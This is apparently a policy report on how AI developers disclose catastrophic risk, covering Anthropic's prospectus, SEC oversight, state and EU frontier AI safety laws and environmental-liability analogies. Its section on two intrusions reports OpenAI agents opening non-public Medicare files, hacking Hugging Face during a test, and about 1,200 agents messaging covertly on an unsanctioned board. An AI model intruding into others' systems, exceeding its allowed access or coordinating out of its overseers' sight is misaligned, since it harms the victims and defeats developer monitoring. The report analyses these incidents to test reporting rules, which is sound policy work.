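SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Its prospectus devoted about 38 of 277 pages (14%) to risk factors, and those pages also had to cover rockets and satellites. Page counts are a crude measure, though. The share of Anthropic's prospectus devoted to risk factors fell from 31% in the September draft (80 of 261 pages) to 28% in the public version, even though the section grew by 13 pages.

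Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must include risk factors in their annual reports. In their reports for 2024, all three treated AI mainly as a source of reputational damage, regulation, lawsuits and investments that might not pay off. Microsoft, for example, warned that flawed algorithms or training data could lead to liability. The companies wrote those reports before the intrusions by AI agents in 2026, when evidence of such behaviour was not yet public. Even so, the contrast with Anthropic is large. According to Reuters, few if any companies before it had suggested that their product could lead to human extinction.

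The materiality test may explain part of the difference. *Basic* measures the magnitude of an event against the whole company, and AI models are only one of several businesses at Alphabet and Microsoft. An accident that would ruin a company selling only AI models might reduce Alphabet's profits for only one quarter. But the test cannot explain why companies don't mention a disaster large enough to bankrupt all of them. They may disagree with Anthropic about the probability of such a disaster, or they may have copied last year's wording. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) finds that many of the AI risk disclosures in companies' annual reports are generic.

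### Why the share price settles nothing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. Anthropic (2026) announced the offering of 980 million shares on 18 November, the day the SEC declared its registration effective, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and raised a record of about $81 billion.

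The warning was already public when Anthropic set the lower range, and Reuters had reported it in September. The rise to $83 therefore can't be a reaction to learning about it, and doesn't show that investors read the warning and decided the danger was small. Hürriyet Daily News attributes the price to enthusiasm for AI stocks. The valuation was below the $2 trillion that some had expected, but that doesn't show that the warning put investors off, since interest rates and fears of an AI bubble could explain the shortfall.

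If everyone dies, Anthropic's shares will be worth nothing, but so will its bonds and every other company's shares, as thezvi points out when comparing the stock with the bond. The risk of extinction therefore gives an investor choosing between them no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares, even if the investor believes Amodei's estimate. The risk of a smaller catastrophe that would ruin Anthropic but not other companies should lower the price, but nobody can separate that discount from everything else that affects the value of a fast-growing company.

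The warning may even help to sell shares. According to Boston 25 News, AI's enormous risk and its potential are together, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, because the company presents itself to business customers as the responsible developer.

Investors did react to news about AI safety in September, when the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion over two days after Amodei called for slower development. Traders worried that companies would buy fewer chips. Shares recovered after Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that slower development would not mean less investment. Because investors were reacting to how a slowdown might affect their portfolios, the episode provides little evidence of how they priced the risk of a catastrophe.

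### Whether incidents reach the filings

Warnings about future harm are hard to test, but researchers can check whether companies tell investors about past harm. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found 307 involving 21 publicly traded US companies.

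For each incident, they read the annual, quarterly and event-driven reports that the company filed over the next 12 months and classified the strongest disclosure they found. The tiers, from strongest to weakest, were disclosure of the incident itself, disclosure of a directly related legal consequence such as a lawsuit, general language about the same technology or type of harm, and nothing related. The companies specifically identified only four of the 307 incidents, about 1.3%.

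That figure is not a rate of lawbreaking, because companies only have to report material facts, and many AI incidents are too small to matter financially to a company of this size. The incidents also come from few companies, with an average of about 15 incidents each, so the habits of a handful of legal departments could determine the result. When the paper appeared in October 2026, companies had not yet had a full 12 months to report incidents from the last year of the study in a filing. Cherry-picking is less of a worry because the researchers registered their design in advance and had a second person check the matching of incidents to companies without seeing the first result.

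The study also leaves out more than three-quarters of the incidents it started with, because it could not match them to a US-listed domestic company. The remaining incidents are a useful test of how well securities filings record AI failures. The filings seem to record them poorly, even if every company obeyed the law.

A second study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), starts from 1,901 incidents and checks whether a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident happened, and whether its next report changed. It separates companies that had disclosed no AI harms from those that had disclosed only different ones. It does not count a sentence as a response to an incident if the sentence would fit several incidents equally well. By that standard, a company could not claim that a standing warning about "harmful outputs" had informed investors about a particular break-in.

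### Whether specific warnings inform investors more

Lawyers often describe risk factors as boilerplate, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and that investors incorporated the information into share prices. This suggests that even a warning without numbers can be informative.

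Specific wording seems to inform investors more. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count names, places, dates and amounts in risk factors, relative to the length of the text. Markets reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' underlying risk. By this measure, Anthropic's sentence on existential risk would score close to zero, while a dated account of a model breaking into a named company would score well. But the measure only counts details, so a careful explanation of how a model might deceive its testers would also score poorly if it contained no names or numbers.

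Warnings can also lose their effect as more companies use them. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that market reactions to risk-factor disclosures about difficulty raising money weakened after the 2008 financial crisis, when companies had more reason to add warnings as protection against lawsuits. If every AI company copied Anthropic's language, investors could no longer use it to tell whether a developer was worried or just following legal advice.

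These findings concern ordinary business risks, which occur often enough for researchers to compare warnings with later results. They support asking developers for concrete facts such as incidents, failed tests and insurance limits, but they give less reason to expect investors to respond sensibly to an estimated probability of catastrophe, because such estimates have no track record.

### What the SEC is looking for

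David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters on 30 October 2026, four days after Anthropic's prospectus appeared, that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said his main concern was "accurate disclosures about material information" and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide it. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) places the remarks in the context of a possible AI bubble and circular deals, in which a chipmaker, for example, might invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products.

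A legal commentary in National Law Review (2026) interprets Woodcock's remarks the same way. It advises companies to explain their spending commitments, their dependence on a few customers and their path to profit, and warns that generic descriptions may not be enough. None of Woodcock's reported remarks concerned catastrophic harm to the public. His general principle would cover a developer that hid a serious incident from its shareholders, but he gave no sign that the SEC expects companies to estimate their catastrophic-risk exposure. The agency also has no disclosure rule specific to AI catastrophes, though it once tried to adopt one for climate risk.

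### Companies that have not listed

OpenAI does not have to publish any of these documents because it is private. It does not plan to list until 2027, and Altman cited safety concerns when he ruled out a listing in 2026. Anti-fraud law also covers sales of private shares, so OpenAI may not deceive its investors, but it can tell them about its risks in confidence. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, reports only how that stake affects Microsoft.

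The gap is awkward because OpenAI has had many incidents. Reuters counted more than 15 that became public within two months in 2026, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed some of them, and outside researchers or the Australian prime minister revealed others. A prospectus would have put the material ones in one document, with legal liability for omitting them.

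In 2012, the JOBS Act made it easier for large companies to stay private. Until then, a company with more than $10 million in assets generally had to start public reporting once it had 500 registered shareholders. The Act raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or professional investors, and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, calls on Congress to reverse these changes, so that large AI companies would have to report even if they did not sell shares to the public.

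They also propose a dedicated report for AI incidents, modelled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which gives a company four business days to report an incident after deciding it is material. Major outages and systematic model failures would count. But they deliberately limit the proposal to material impacts, excluding what they call abstract capabilities. If OpenAI discovered that an unreleased model could help someone start a pandemic, it would not have to file a report until something had gone wrong.

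## Checking what AI safety laws already make developers publish

AI safety laws apply to a frontier developer whether or not it sells shares to the public, so they cover OpenAI even though securities filings do not. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that share its "core regulatory template" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how developers can comply with them.

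### Whom the laws cover and what counts as a catastrophe

California's law, SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion). Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same thresholds. A developer that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue is therefore exempt from most of the duties.

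The EU threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU rules apply to every company with a model of that size deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

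All three states define a catastrophic risk in the same words, as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

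Criminals who direct a model step by step through an attack on a power grid are supervising it, so under the oversight condition the attack might not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it did $5 billion of damage or the $5 trillion in Dean Ball's example. A prosecutor could argue that a model with disabled safeguards has evaded its developer's control, but the definition doesn't make clear whether this counts. The EU code covers cyber offence in general, as well as harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out.

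The definition also counts only part of the economic loss. It covers tangible and intangible property, but not a fall in share values, and probably not lost wages or output, which would make up much of the cost of a pandemic. A pandemic would still meet the definition because of the deaths, but the definition would not distinguish it from an accident that killed 51 people.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

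A large developer in California must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

The company must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document developers already publish with new models, is enough if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can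 without defeating their purpose.

Officials receive two kinds of document that the public does not: incident reports, and summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from models that the company uses internally. The summaries are normally due every three months. California lets a developer choose a different reasonable schedule on its own, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. All three states exempt both kinds of document from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

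Under the EU code, developers send their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Most duties start 1 January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
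| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ calculations | Same | Same | At least 10²⁵ |
| Published | Framework; report on each new model | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where necessary |
| Officials only | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Same | Same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
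| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, developers have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report that identifies its root cause.

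The state fines are small. For a company that barely counts as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. That share shrinks as the company grows, but the EU maximum increases with company size. California's incident-reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, though only large ones can be fined for violating it.

### How a company's own framework binds it

None of the state laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and then have a legal duty to follow them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. SB 53 does not itself require those tests, but if the developer releases a model without them, California's attorney general can seek a fine for violating the framework. If the developer also claims to have followed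 the framework, that false statement may be a second violation.

California and New York prohibit any frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban is not limited to documents that the law requires, so a misleading passage in a prospectus, blog post or interview could violate it. This closes part of the gap left by securities law, because the attorney general would not need to show that investors had relied on the statement or that the company had any public shareholders. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

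Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because both require transparency and leave the public to judge. A developer's lawyers have reason to prefer vague phrases such as "appropriate testing" in its disclosures, because a precise promise is easier to break. New York tries to limit this by requiring the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail". A developer can also change an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

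Enforcement depends on somebody noticing a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 makes such tips more likely by protecting employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a violation. Illinois addresses the objection more directly by adding an annual compliance audit from 2028.

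### What New York's financial regulator could ask for

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois's go to a similar agency and the attorney general. New York instead creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Compared with an emergency agency, which knows how to respond to a disaster, a financial regulator is more used to assessing whether a company could pay for one.

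Before a large developer can operate a frontier model in New York, it must file an ownership statement with the office. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years. The department will also charge large developers a share of the cost of running the law. This compulsory, industry-wide charge pays for supervision, not for safety research or compensation.

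The Act leaves room for the office to require more disclosure. The ownership statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate clause lets the office consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The examples in that clause concern incidents, plans and frameworks, so a developer might object that its insurance policies are a different subject. The office could answer that a company's ability to pay affects how careful it is. It would have a much weaker case for making developers buy insurance or hold reserves, because the Act gives it no solvency standard to enforce.

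California's emergency office has no comparable power to add to the list, so adding a financial disclosure would take a new law. SB 53 lets the office write rules that accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's. It also requires another department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

### The missing loss estimate

The texts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to estimate a catastrophe's cost in dollars, report their insurance cover or prove that they could pay. Nor do the Illinois provisions on frameworks, model reports, audits and incidents. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) compared the three laws and lists audits, machine-readable summaries and a broader federal safe harbour as the new features in Illinois, but does not mention insurance. Kodama and Chen's summary of the EU code lists no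 financial duty either.

The state laws require developers to assess whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer that concludes the model could do so does not have to say whether the likely damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion. It also does not have to give a probability, because the laws put no number on "foreseeable and material" risk.

These laws could still support a duty to report exposure. They specify which companies are covered, define a class of disasters and require developers to assess the risk that their models cause one. The ban on false statements would also apply to a published loss estimate, and the good-faith exception would protect a company whose honest estimate turned out to be wrong. Because of that exception, companies may be less afraid to give a figure than they are in an IPO prospectus.

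### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which House members introduced in July, would apply a similar template nationally. It counts a developer as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The spending test would cover well-funded companies with few customers, which the state laws largely miss.

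The bill also corrects the states' treatment of cyberattacks by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. An attack could then count even if a human directed it. Developers would have to give the Commerce Department unredacted copies of documents that they redact for the public. They could delay publishing a report on a model released under confidentiality for security reasons, provided the department received the report by the time of release.

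The bill would penalize developers up to $1 million for each day of a violation. A company that missed a deadline by a month could in principle owe $30 million, which is a stronger deterrent than a single state fine. But the bill is weaker than the state laws on false statements. It punishes them only if the developer makes them knowingly and in its reports on particular models, so a misleading interview would not count.

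The bill comes closer than any enacted law to requiring a judgment of how large the exposure is. For the largest developers, licensed outside organizations would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. They would probably need at least a rough estimate of losses to do this. But the bill does not require them to state it in dollars, and the public versions of their reports may contain redactions. Its disclosure and assessment provisions do not require insurance or proof of ability to pay.

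Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Testing the reporting rules against two intrusions

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. In the other case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident.

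California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. It requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which the other two states define the same way. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, also counts. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

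The Medicare intrusion does not appear to fit any of these categories. Nobody died, and opening someone else's files does not in itself deceive OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to fitting. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. If they hid this from OpenAI, it might count as deception. The law excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, but this was a test of hacking. OpenAI would have been the first to judge all of these points, and it could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report.

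Even if both incidents had qualified, the reporting deadlines would have been of limited help. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI learned about the Medicare files on or after 26 August, it could have waited until 10 September and still met the deadline. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 3 September at the latest. In the Hugging Face incident, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, a week after the victim made the attack public. An earlier report would have been useful mainly for telling officials whose agents were responsible.

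The EU code fits better because a "serious cybersecurity breach" does not have to injure anyone. If the Medicare intrusion was serious enough, and the five-day deadline ran from when OpenAI learned of it, the code would have required OpenAI to tell the AI Office by 5 September. It is less clear how the code applies to a model that a company is still testing, which matters for the Hugging Face case. The Commission also had no enforcement powers in July.

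The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps the Medicare one. It counts any "loss of control" of a model as an incident, even if no one is killed or injured, and its reporting deadline is 72 hours. But the bill does not define loss of control. Agents that break out of a test clearly seem to qualify, but an agent that opens a file it should have left alone might not.

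The longest delay in the Medicare case was between the intrusion in June and its discovery in August, and none of these deadlines would have shortened it. To do that, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents closely enough to notice an intrusion. The state frameworks must describe how a company identifies critical safety incidents, but the company decides how closely to monitor, and these laws don't require it to look for intrusions that fall outside the definition of such an incident.

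An early report might not have reached Australia either. California's law allows the state to share incident reports with its legislature, governor and state agencies and with the federal government, but does not list foreign governments. New York's broader wording, "other governmental entities", might include them. The incident provisions of all three laws and the bill contain no duty to tell an organization that an agent has entered its systems.

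## What the reporting of environmental liabilities required and achieved

US companies already have to estimate the cost of some of the harm they do to others, a step the AI safety laws leave out. They must record the expected cost of cleaning up old pollution and of closing a mine, factory or reactor at the end of its life. Many factories also have to publish how much of each toxic chemical they release, even if they owe nobody money for it. These duties are decades old, so there is evidence on whether companies obeyed them and what changed as a result.

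### Cleaning up past pollution

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make companies clean up hazardous waste sites or pay for the work. The law applies to past and present owners of a site and to companies that sent or transported waste there. Any one of them may have to pay the whole bill, even if it contributed very little of the waste. The EPA's priority list had 1,340 active sites in March 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office.

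ASC 410-30, the US accounting rule for environmental clean-ups, adds a presumption to the general test for uncertain losses. Deloitte's *Chapter 3 — Accounting for Environmental Obligations* explains that if a claim over a site is probable and the company has a link to the site, its accountants must presume that it will lose. A liability can be probable even if the company has not heard from the EPA. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company knows about contamination that regulators have not discovered and does not intend to clean it up until they force it to. It still has a probable liability if it believes that regulators would order a clean-up once they found out.

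Nobody knows the full cost of a clean-up at the start, so accountants estimate it in parts. A company that cannot yet estimate the clean-up must still record its share of the cost of studying how far the contamination extends. In another of Deloitte's examples, the study will cost between $5 million and $15 million, and the company expects to owe between 2% and 5% of it. No figure in either range is a better estimate than any other, so the company records the lowest amount, $100,000 (2% of $5 million). Its share could be as high as $750,000, and neither figure includes the clean-up itself.

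The recorded amount can jump when the study is finished. Deloitte describes a site where the EPA's study lists four possible remedies costing between $500 million and $1.5 billion. A company that had recorded only its 15% share of the study's cost must now add at least its minimum share of the clean-up cost. If that share is also 15%, the company adds $75 million, based on the $500 million remedy. It cannot choose "no action" as the cheapest remedy and record zero.

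Companies were slow to report these costs. In 1993 and 1994, a group of insurers asked the standards body ASTM for help because they faced large pollution and asbestos claims from policyholders whose annual reports had shown no material liabilities. According to ASTM's *Standard Guide for Disclosure of Environmental Liabilities* (2021), such liabilities were also bankrupting companies more often, with little warning beyond standard language about uncertain costs.

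SEC staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 92 in 1993 to improve the reporting of environmental liabilities. Before then, according to a 1995 SEC speech, companies had followed different practices and some had not clearly shown the full size of their possible costs. Under the bulletin's current text, in the SEC's *Topic 5*, companies cannot replace the usual note on a material, reasonably possible loss with a statement that they do not expect it to be material. The staff may also expect companies to explain their main assumptions, when they will have to pay, who else shares the cost, and whether their insurers might dispute the claim or go bankrupt.

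Most of that list would also suit an AI developer, because a company can describe its insurance and assumptions before it knows the total loss. But the bulletin applies to events that have already happened.

### Closing a site

ASC 410-20 covers asset retirement obligations, which are legal duties to dismantle or clean up a facility when a company stops using it. The rule grew out of a project on nuclear decommissioning that began in 1994, according to the magazine CFO. A company must record the obligation when it arises, which may be when it builds the facility, even if payment is decades away.

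Because the payment is years away, the company records its present value. Deloitte's *4.4 Initial Recognition of AROs and ARCs* gives the example of a facility that will cost $75,000 to retire in 15 years. At a discount rate of 8.5% a year, the company divides $75,000 by 1.085 to the power of 15 and gets $22,060. It records that amount as a liability and also adds it to the cost of the facility. The liability then grows by 8.5% a year, or about $1,875 in the first year, until it reaches $75,000 when the payment is due. By then, the company has recorded the whole $75,000 as expenses.

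The recorded debt depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5%, the same obligation would start at about $36,100. If the payment were due in 100 years, not 15, the company would record about $21 at the 8.5% rate. Under this rule, the rate also depends on the company's credit standing, so a financially weak company records a smaller debt than a strong one for the same job. Bulletin 92 avoids this problem for the clean-ups it covers by capping the rate at the interest on nearly risk-free investments and requiring companies to disclose the undiscounted total. A report on catastrophic-risk exposure would need a similar rule, since the companies least able to pay would otherwise show the smallest figures for the same exposure.

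Accountants also treat uncertainty differently under ASC 410-20. If a company does not know when or how it will retire a facility, it assigns probabilities to the possible dates and methods and records the weighted average cost. Accountants can therefore work with probabilities when the obligation itself is certain. But the standard covers only the predictable consequences of normal operation. An AI catastrophe would be much more like an accidental oil spill, which the standard excludes and for which a company records clean-up costs only after the spill has happened.

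### Whether companies reported what they owed

Outsiders usually struggle to check compliance because companies decide for themselves what is material. The SEC's threshold of 10% of current assets also applies to environmental cases, but the agency added a fixed dollar threshold for those brought by a government authority. A company had to report such a case, however little it mattered to its finances, unless it reasonably expected the penalty to be less than $100,000. In 2020, the SEC raised this threshold to $300,000 and let companies choose a higher one, up to $1 million or 1% of current assets, whichever is lower. Researchers can check compliance with a fixed threshold by taking a list of penalties and looking for each one in the company's filings.

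An EPA-sponsored review in 1998 found that 74% of companies in proceedings that could bring a penalty of $100,000 or more had not told the SEC about them. The figure is unreliable, though people have cited it ever since. GAO's *Environmental Disclosure* (2004) mentions two EPA studies of this kind, apparently including the 1998 review, that the EPA never published because it doubted their methods. When EPA officials checked one study's results, they found that many companies had disclosed what the contractor had counted as missing. Some had done so before the period the contractor searched, and the contractor's search terms had missed others.

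A later study found almost the same percentage. According to CFO, Andrea Romi, then a doctoral candidate, examined 309 companies that the EPA had penalized between 1996 and 2005 and found that 72% had not followed the rule. The University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* reports that Romi considered the omissions intentional and blamed weak enforcement. That the two percentages are similar is poor evidence that either is right, because both studies could have missed disclosures when searching filings. A missing disclosure also doesn't show whether a company hid a penalty or overlooked the rule.

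Romi also found that companies that reported their penalties lost market value, while those that did not report them fared better. This would give managers a reason to break the rule. However, Peters and Romi found in *Discretionary compliance with mandatory environmental disclosures* that companies were more likely to disclose larger penalties, so some of the loss in value may reflect bigger offenses rather than the disclosure.

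GAO tried to determine whether companies disclosed enough about the environment and concluded that nobody could tell. It collected 27 studies from 1995 to 2003 and set aside 12 that either had severe flaws in their methods or did not address its questions. Nine of the remaining 15 tried to assess whether disclosure was adequate, and most concluded that it was not, but they relied on the researchers' own reading of the SEC's rules. A company that discloses little may have no liabilities, may have decided that they are immaterial, or may be breaking the rules, and an outsider would need its internal records to know which. A law that let AI developers decide what was material would leave researchers with the same problem.

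There is better evidence that clear instructions help. One study that GAO summarized followed nearly 200 companies, each linked to several hazardous waste sites, and found that more of them reported environmental liabilities after Bulletin 92 appeared. Companies also seem more willing to give numbers once a law has settled what they must do. In their filings for 1990, the year Congress tightened the Clean Air Act, 22 of 38 coal-burning utilities estimated what the new rules would cost them. GAO later reviewed the 2003 filings of 20 utilities with high carbon dioxide emissions. Of these, 19 discussed possible limits on greenhouse gases and generally said the effect could be material, but none gave a dollar figure. The two samples may differ in other ways, but AI developers warning about a catastrophe today are more like the second group.

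The SEC did little to find out which companies were breaking the rules. Between 1999 and 2003, it reviewed between 8% and 20% of annual filings each year, and GAO could identify only four enforcement actions over environmental disclosure since 1977. For a time, the EPA regularly sent the SEC data on its cases, but it organized the data by facility, and SEC staff could not easily work out which publicly traded company owned each one. GAO records that by June 2005, after its report, the SEC had gained access to the EPA's non-public enforcement data. An AI incident register would have the same problem if it named a model or a subsidiary but not the parent company.

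More scrutiny can also make companies less open. Zakota, an accounting researcher, studied more than 60,000 earnings calls by 2,811 US-listed companies between 2002 and 2019 and found that EPA scrutiny reduced the quantity and quality of voluntary environmental disclosure by 18% on average (Maryland Smith Research, 2025). A regulator that investigates AI developers should therefore not count on them to volunteer information about risks.

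The EPA itself read companies' financial reports. *On the EPA's Radar* (Li and Wang, 2024) tracked the agency's downloads of SEC filings and found that it retrieved many, especially for companies in highly polluting industries. The agency was more likely to look at filings during enforcement investigations, possibly to learn whether a company was solvent and profitable. This suggests that a report on an AI developer's ability to pay could be useful to regulators even if investors ignored it.

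### What happened when factories published their emissions

In 1986, Congress ordered manufacturers to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals if they exceeded set thresholds. The EPA publishes the results by chemical and factory in the Toxics Release Inventory. Previously, the public had no comparable national record. A factory must report even if its releases are legal, harm nobody and make no difference to the company's finances, so the duty doesn't depend on a liability or a judgment about materiality.

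Investors reacted when the first figures came out in 1989. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) used an event study, which compares a share's return with the return expected given the rest of the market. Companies in the inventory lost a statistically significant average of $4.1 million in value on the day of publication. This figure reflects the losses investors expected the news to cause the company, for example through regulation or a damaged reputation, not the harm to people living near its factories. Hamilton also found that print journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution.

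Later studies found that the market reaction depends on the setting. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compared three highly polluting industries and found a different market response in each. In *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (2012), Massier and Römer showed that German companies lost value when the European emissions register appeared, even though Germany already had advanced environmental regulation. Earlier research had found that the inventory had no effect on households, but Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that additional data changed their beliefs about local pollution.

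Reported releases also fell, and were 46% lower in 1999 than in 1988 even though the economy grew rapidly, according to Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?*. Many people credited the decline to publication because the reporting law did not require factories to reduce these releases.

Both the size of the fall and its cause are open to doubt. Factories calculate their own figures, often from estimates rather than measurements. A factory can reduce its total without necessarily making the air cleaner, by changing how it estimates, switching to an unlisted chemical, or using slightly less of a chemical to drop below the threshold. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, a 46% fall in weight could mean a much larger or smaller fall in harm.

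The evidence that the Toxics Release Inventory caused factories to cut their toxic releases is weaker than the inventory's reputation suggests. Bui points out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies, which measure how investors responded, not what factories did. Some of the other environmental rules that factories faced in those years may have reduced toxic releases as a side effect. The inventory is good evidence that comparable public figures get attention, but weaker evidence that they make an industry safer.

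### Proof that the money exists

A company can report a closure cost accurately for 30 years and still be unable to pay it when it comes due. Regulators of coal mines and nuclear reactors therefore require financial assurance, which is proof that a company can pay, in the form of a bond, insurance or money set aside.

A 1977 federal law requires a coal company to post a bond before it gets a permit for a surface mine. The bond has to cover the regulator's cost of restoring the land if the company defaults. Usually the company pays a surety company to guarantee the bond, or hands over collateral. But the law also lets states accept a self-bond, which is little more than the company's own promise to pay. To qualify, the company has to pass financial tests, such as having an A credit rating or a low ratio of debts to net worth.

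The tests failed when the coal market collapsed. Three companies with large self-bonds went bankrupt: Alpha Natural Resources in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Some companies had qualified on the accounts of a subsidiary while the parent company carried heavy debts. Alpha had about $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming, and the state settled for a priority claim of about $61 million, or 15 cents on the dollar. Wyoming did not have to pay the rest, because the mines kept operating and their owners later replaced the self-bonds with stronger guarantees. If the mines had closed, the state might have had to pay most of the reclamation costs.

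Self-bonding failed because the promise was worth least when the state was most likely to need it. An AI developer's promise to pay for a catastrophe from its own resources would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because the catastrophe itself would destroy much of the company's value. OpenAI's idea of using investors' money for self-insurance would be safer than a self-bond only if the money were in a separate account that other creditors could not reach.

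The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is stricter and sets a minimum amount that each reactor owner must have available for decommissioning. For a large reactor of the most common type, the minimum is $105 million in 1986 prices, which the owner adjusts for changes in the cost of labor, energy and waste burial. Most owners pay into a trust fund outside their control. Owners report to the NRC how much they need, how much they have saved and how they will raise the rest. They do this at least every two years, and every year once a reactor is within five years of closing. They may normally assume that the money will earn no more than 2% a year above inflation, which prevents them from using an optimistic forecast to hide a shortfall.

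These reports allow the NRC to act before the money runs out. After the 2008 financial crisis reduced the funds' value, the agency asked the owners of 18 plants how they would deal with projected shortfalls. It could expect an answer because it licenses the reactors. But the minimum covers only removing radioactive contamination, not storing spent fuel or restoring the land. It also applies only to a planned closure. Owners carry separate accident insurance for a meltdown.

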